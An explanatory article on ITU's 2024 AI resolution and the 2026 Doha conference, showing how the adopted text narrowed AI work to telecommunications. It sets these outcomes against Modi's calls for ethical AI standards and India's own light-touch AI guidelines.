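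If a phone company uses AI to steer traffic away from overloaded masts, a study group could write a Recommendation under Resolution 101 on how to test whether the system is reliable and hard to tamper with. The resolution gives study groups no role when a bank uses AI to decide who gets a loan, however unfair the decisions are, even though that case is much closer to what people usually mean by ethical AI.

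The remaining clauses are about cooperation. The director of ITU-T's secretariat has to share information among members, support AI for Good (ITU's platform for finding practical uses of AI) and give technical guidance, particularly to developing countries. The resolution also invites but does not require members to contribute to international standards work "on AI technologies". This is the only clause about making standards that isn't limited to telecommunications.

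The words "ethics" and "privacy" do not appear in the text. "Safe" appears once, in the title of a UN resolution. Trustworthiness appears only in a background clause, which sets out the aim of using standards to improve the "efficiency, capabilities and trustworthiness" of networks that use AI. The matching instruction to the study groups covers tools to improve efficiency and capabilities but omits trustworthiness.

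That omission has some practical effect. The Internet Society, a non-profit that promotes an open internet, explains in its table of the results, *ITU World Telecommunication Standardization Assembly 2024 (WTSA-24)* (2024), that background clauses contain no actions, although members can cite them later to justify new work. A government that wants ITU-T to study trustworthy AI can therefore cite the phrase, but the assembly has not instructed any study group to begin. It did separately tell several study groups to coordinate their discussions of "trust" and "trustworthiness", which the Internet Society thought worth watching closely.

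ITU's closing release described the resolution more generously, as a decision to prioritise "responsible, safe, and inclusive AI". ITU had used the same words six days earlier to describe the aim of an AI standards summit, and may simply have reused them. TelecomTV's *ITU lays ‘solid foundation for our digital future’ at WTSA-24* copied the description almost word for word. Someone who read only these accounts would expect the resolution to be about AI safety.

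### How the AI text changed

The assembly had three proposals to work from. One came from the Asia-Pacific countries, one from a regional group of mostly former Soviet states, and one from Australia, Canada and the United States.

The Asia-Pacific proposal, the Asia-Pacific Telecommunity's *Draft new resolution [APT-AI]* (2024), was about making AI safe and trustworthy in telecommunications. According to its French version, *Projet de nouvelle résolution [APT-AI]* (2024), the members thought ITU-T had a role in writing standards for this and wanted the new resolution to complement Resolution 214. The rival proposal, Australia, Canada and the United States' *Draft new resolution [AUS/CAN/USA-AI]* (2024), was about AI "in support of" telecommunications. The three countries submitted it a day later, judging by the date on its French version, *Projet de nouvelle résolution [AUS/CAN/USA-AI]* (2024).

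The first title presents AI as something that could go wrong and that standards should make safe, while the second presents it as a useful tool. The assembly's working text, *Draft New Resolution [AI]* (2024), which ITU posted on 20 October, used the second title.

| Text | Date in 2024 | Purpose of ITU-T's AI work, according to the title |
|---|---|---|
| Asia-Pacific draft | 22 September | "to ensure artificial intelligence safety and trustworthiness in telecommunications/ICTs" |
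| Australian, Canadian and US draft | 23 September | "in support of telecommunications/ICT" |
| Assembly's working draft | 20 October | "in support of telecommunications/ICTs" |
| Resolution 101 | By 24 October | "in support of telecommunications/information and communication technologies" |

The references to trustworthiness in the background may be a concession to the Asia-Pacific side.

The Internet Society concluded that several proposals had suggested a broad scope for AI standards and that the assembly had limited it to telecommunications. The group has long opposed a larger role for ITU in the internet, so it had reason to welcome a narrow text, but the resolution's wording supports its reading. However, the title of the Asia-Pacific draft was already limited to telecommunications, and the bigger loss from that draft was the aim of ensuring safety.

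The Indian government listed the AI resolution among its key proposals. *ITU to prioritise global standards on DPI and AI after India push* (Chakraborty, 2024) and TelecomTV also credited it to India. This overstates India's role. The Asia-Pacific Telecommunity's web page for the regional draft, *New Res (AI)*, lists a Chinese delegate as the lead, assisted by Indian official Avinash Agarwal and delegates from Malaysia and Iran. India helped write only one of the three proposals, and the adopted title is nearly identical to that of a different one.

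### India's own proposal, and the other half of Modi's request

India submitted a proposal under its own name on digital public infrastructure, the shared systems for purposes such as identity, payments and data exchange on which governments and companies can build services. India's *Draft new resolution [IND-DPI]* (2024) is dated 23 September, so it too predates the speech, and it does not mention AI. Under the proposal, the study groups would write definitions and Recommendations for each kind of system, and guidelines to help other countries adopt them. Digital public infrastructure was much closer than AI to the main subject of Modi's speech, in which he offered to share India's experience with its identity and payment systems.

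The assembly merged India's text with proposals from the Arab and African groups. In the resulting resolution, it told the study groups to develop Recommendations and also ordered a "gap analysis" of which standards are missing. According to the Internet Society, the resolution starts no specific work by itself, although the gap analysis could lead to some. A separate Asia-Pacific proposal on digital identity did not become a resolution. Instead, the assembly told the security study group to continue its existing work.

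Modi had asked for standards on both ethical AI and data privacy, and the assembly did somewhat more on privacy. It revised its cybersecurity resolution to add the protection of data and personally identifiable information. The security study group already had both in its work plan, so the change confirmed existing work.

The assembly also revised a resolution on national computer incident response teams, which help organisations deal with cyberattacks. The resolution was previously about setting up such teams, and it now also covers improving existing ones, including tools for sharing information about incidents. Modi's argument that no country can deal with cyber threats alone supports this kind of cooperation.

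### The UN compact and the standards summit

In September, the UN's Global Digital Compact had called on standards bodies to cooperate on AI standards that uphold safety, reliability, sustainability and human rights. In a press release halfway through the assembly, ITU (2024) presented its AI work as a response to the compact and said it had published over 100 AI standards, with over 150 more in preparation. Most of the uses it named were practical, such as managing networks, compressing video and saving energy in data centres.

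Resolution 101 lists other UN decisions on AI but doesn't cite the compact, and it doesn't mention human rights. ITU could fairly say that it was working on AI standards, as the compact called for, but the assembly did not include the compact's criteria in its instructions.

The International AI Standards Summit, held in the assembly's opening week, aimed to speed up the writing of AI standards. Its three organisers were building a shared database of these standards and leading a collaboration, announced that May, on watermarking AI-generated material and detecting deepfakes. Modi had asked about watermarks in December 2023, so the collaboration is closer to a question he had raised about AI than Resolution 101 is.

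These activities all relate to Modi's request for standards. None of the assembly's eight new resolutions contains "dos and don'ts" for technology or begins work on a global framework. As host, India could have put forward a resolution on the framework, but its own proposal was about digital public infrastructure.

### India's policy at home

On 5 October 2024, ten days before the speech, India's minister for electronics and information technology, Ashwini Vaishnaw, discussed AI regulation at the *Economic Times* Startup Awards. According to Nadkarni, he said India had two models to consider, the American and the European, and he objected to heavy regulation. The European Union had just passed a detailed AI law, while the United States had no comparable federal statute.

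The government took much the same approach on 5 November 2025, when Vaishnaw's ministry published the India AI Governance Guidelines, drafted by a committee under Balaraman Ravindran, a computer scientist at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras. The guidelines advise against a separate AI law for now. They recommend that India apply its existing laws on information technology, data protection, consumers and crime, and amend them where there are gaps. One of the seven guiding principles is "Innovation over Restraint".

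The guidelines are advisory. They propose a governance group to coordinate ministries, an expert committee to advise it, and a role for India's AI Safety Institute in testing and research. They also recommend a national database of AI incidents and common standards for areas such as fairness and content authentication.

The government has made binding rules on one AI risk, deepfakes. In February 2026 it required online platforms to label realistic AI-generated images, audio and video, and cut the time they have to remove unlawful material after an official order from 36 hours to three. Modi had proposed such labels in his conversation with Bill Gates two years earlier.

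Asking the world for AI standards is largely consistent with declining to pass an AI law at home. A government that doesn't want to put technical detail into law needs someone else to work it out, and standards bodies do that. In 2023, India's Telecommunication Engineering Centre, which writes the country's telecom standards, published a voluntary standard for rating the fairness of AI systems. A tester assesses the risk of bias, chooses measures and thresholds, and then runs the tests. If ITU-T adopted something similar, buyers in any country could ask for the test without their parliament passing a law.

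India also has a competitive reason to want common rules, because its startups would be at a disadvantage against foreign rivals if it alone required costly tests. Modi didn't make this argument in New Delhi, but it would explain why a government might support an obligation abroad that it hesitates to impose at home.

The defence works less well for the global framework. A framework that followed Modi's aviation model would require India to give a regulator legal powers to inspect, license and investigate, and the 2025 guidelines create no such regulator. India could say it is waiting for an international agreement before legislating, but it could persuade other governments more easily if it had tried some of the duties itself, as it has with labels.

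### Modi's later calls

Modi has repeated the call several times since the assembly. At the AI Action Summit in Paris on 11 February 2025, which he co-chaired with the French president, he asked for a collective effort to establish governance and standards that reflect shared values, address risks and build trust.

At the G20 summit in Johannesburg on 23 November 2025, Modi proposed a "global compact" on AI, with human oversight, safety by design, transparency and a strict ban on using AI for deepfakes, crime and terrorism. It was his most specific proposal since December 2023. Less than three weeks earlier, his government had published guidelines that favoured innovation over restraint.

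Modi opened the leaders' part of the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi on 19 February 2026 with a five-part vision for AI that included ethical systems, accountable governance and national sovereignty. He also suggested authenticity labels for digital content, like the nutrition labels on food.

### The ITU returns to AI in Doha

ITU's member states took up AI again at their plenipotentiary conference in Doha, from 9 to 27 November 2026. This conference meets every four years and ranks above the standardization assembly. It received six proposals to revise Resolution 214, including a joint one from China, India and Viet Nam, according to Anthony Rutkowski's CircleID commentary, *Maintaining the ITU "Artificial Intelligence" Resolution*. He described five of the six as modest.

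The sixth, from the United States, would have replaced "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" throughout, deleted references to shared concerns and prohibited ITU work that supported AI governance, regulation or ethics. The United States had helped propose the original resolution in 2022. Its new position followed President Trump's speech to the UN on 22 September 2026. In the speech, he adopted the term "super intelligence" and rejected international supervision of the technology, as The New Indian Express' *Trump renames artificial intelligence as 'super intelligence', rejects international regulation of AI* (2026) reported.

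The American text conflicts directly with what Modi asked for in 2024. ITU could still write standards for AI in networks, but a standard on ethical AI would be outside its powers.

India's junior communications minister, Chandra Sekhar Pemmasani, argued in Doha that developing countries should have a greater say in technology standards, according to Prokerala's *Developing nations must have greater role in shaping global tech standards* (2026). Member states also re-elected India to the ITU Council, which oversees the organisation between conferences, as Prokerala's *India re-elected to ITU Council at Plenipotentiary Conference in Doha* (2026) reported.

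The conference agreed to promote the "secure and interoperable use of AI technologies" and to support international AI standards that make communications more efficient and resilient, according to *Governments strengthen global cooperation on digital technologies* (Gibson, 2026). It also promised to help developing countries with AI skills. Like Resolution 101, the agreement treats AI mainly as a way to improve networks, and its published summary again leaves out ethics.

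The summary would fit either adoption or rejection of the American ban, since the ban would still have allowed technical work on security. Of the 179 member states that took part, 158 signed the conference's Final Acts, according to CircleID's *ITU Sets Four-Year Priorities for Network Resilience, Connectivity and AI Standards*. ITU has restricted the provisional text to authorised users, so the public cannot yet check what the text allows ITU to do about AI ethics.
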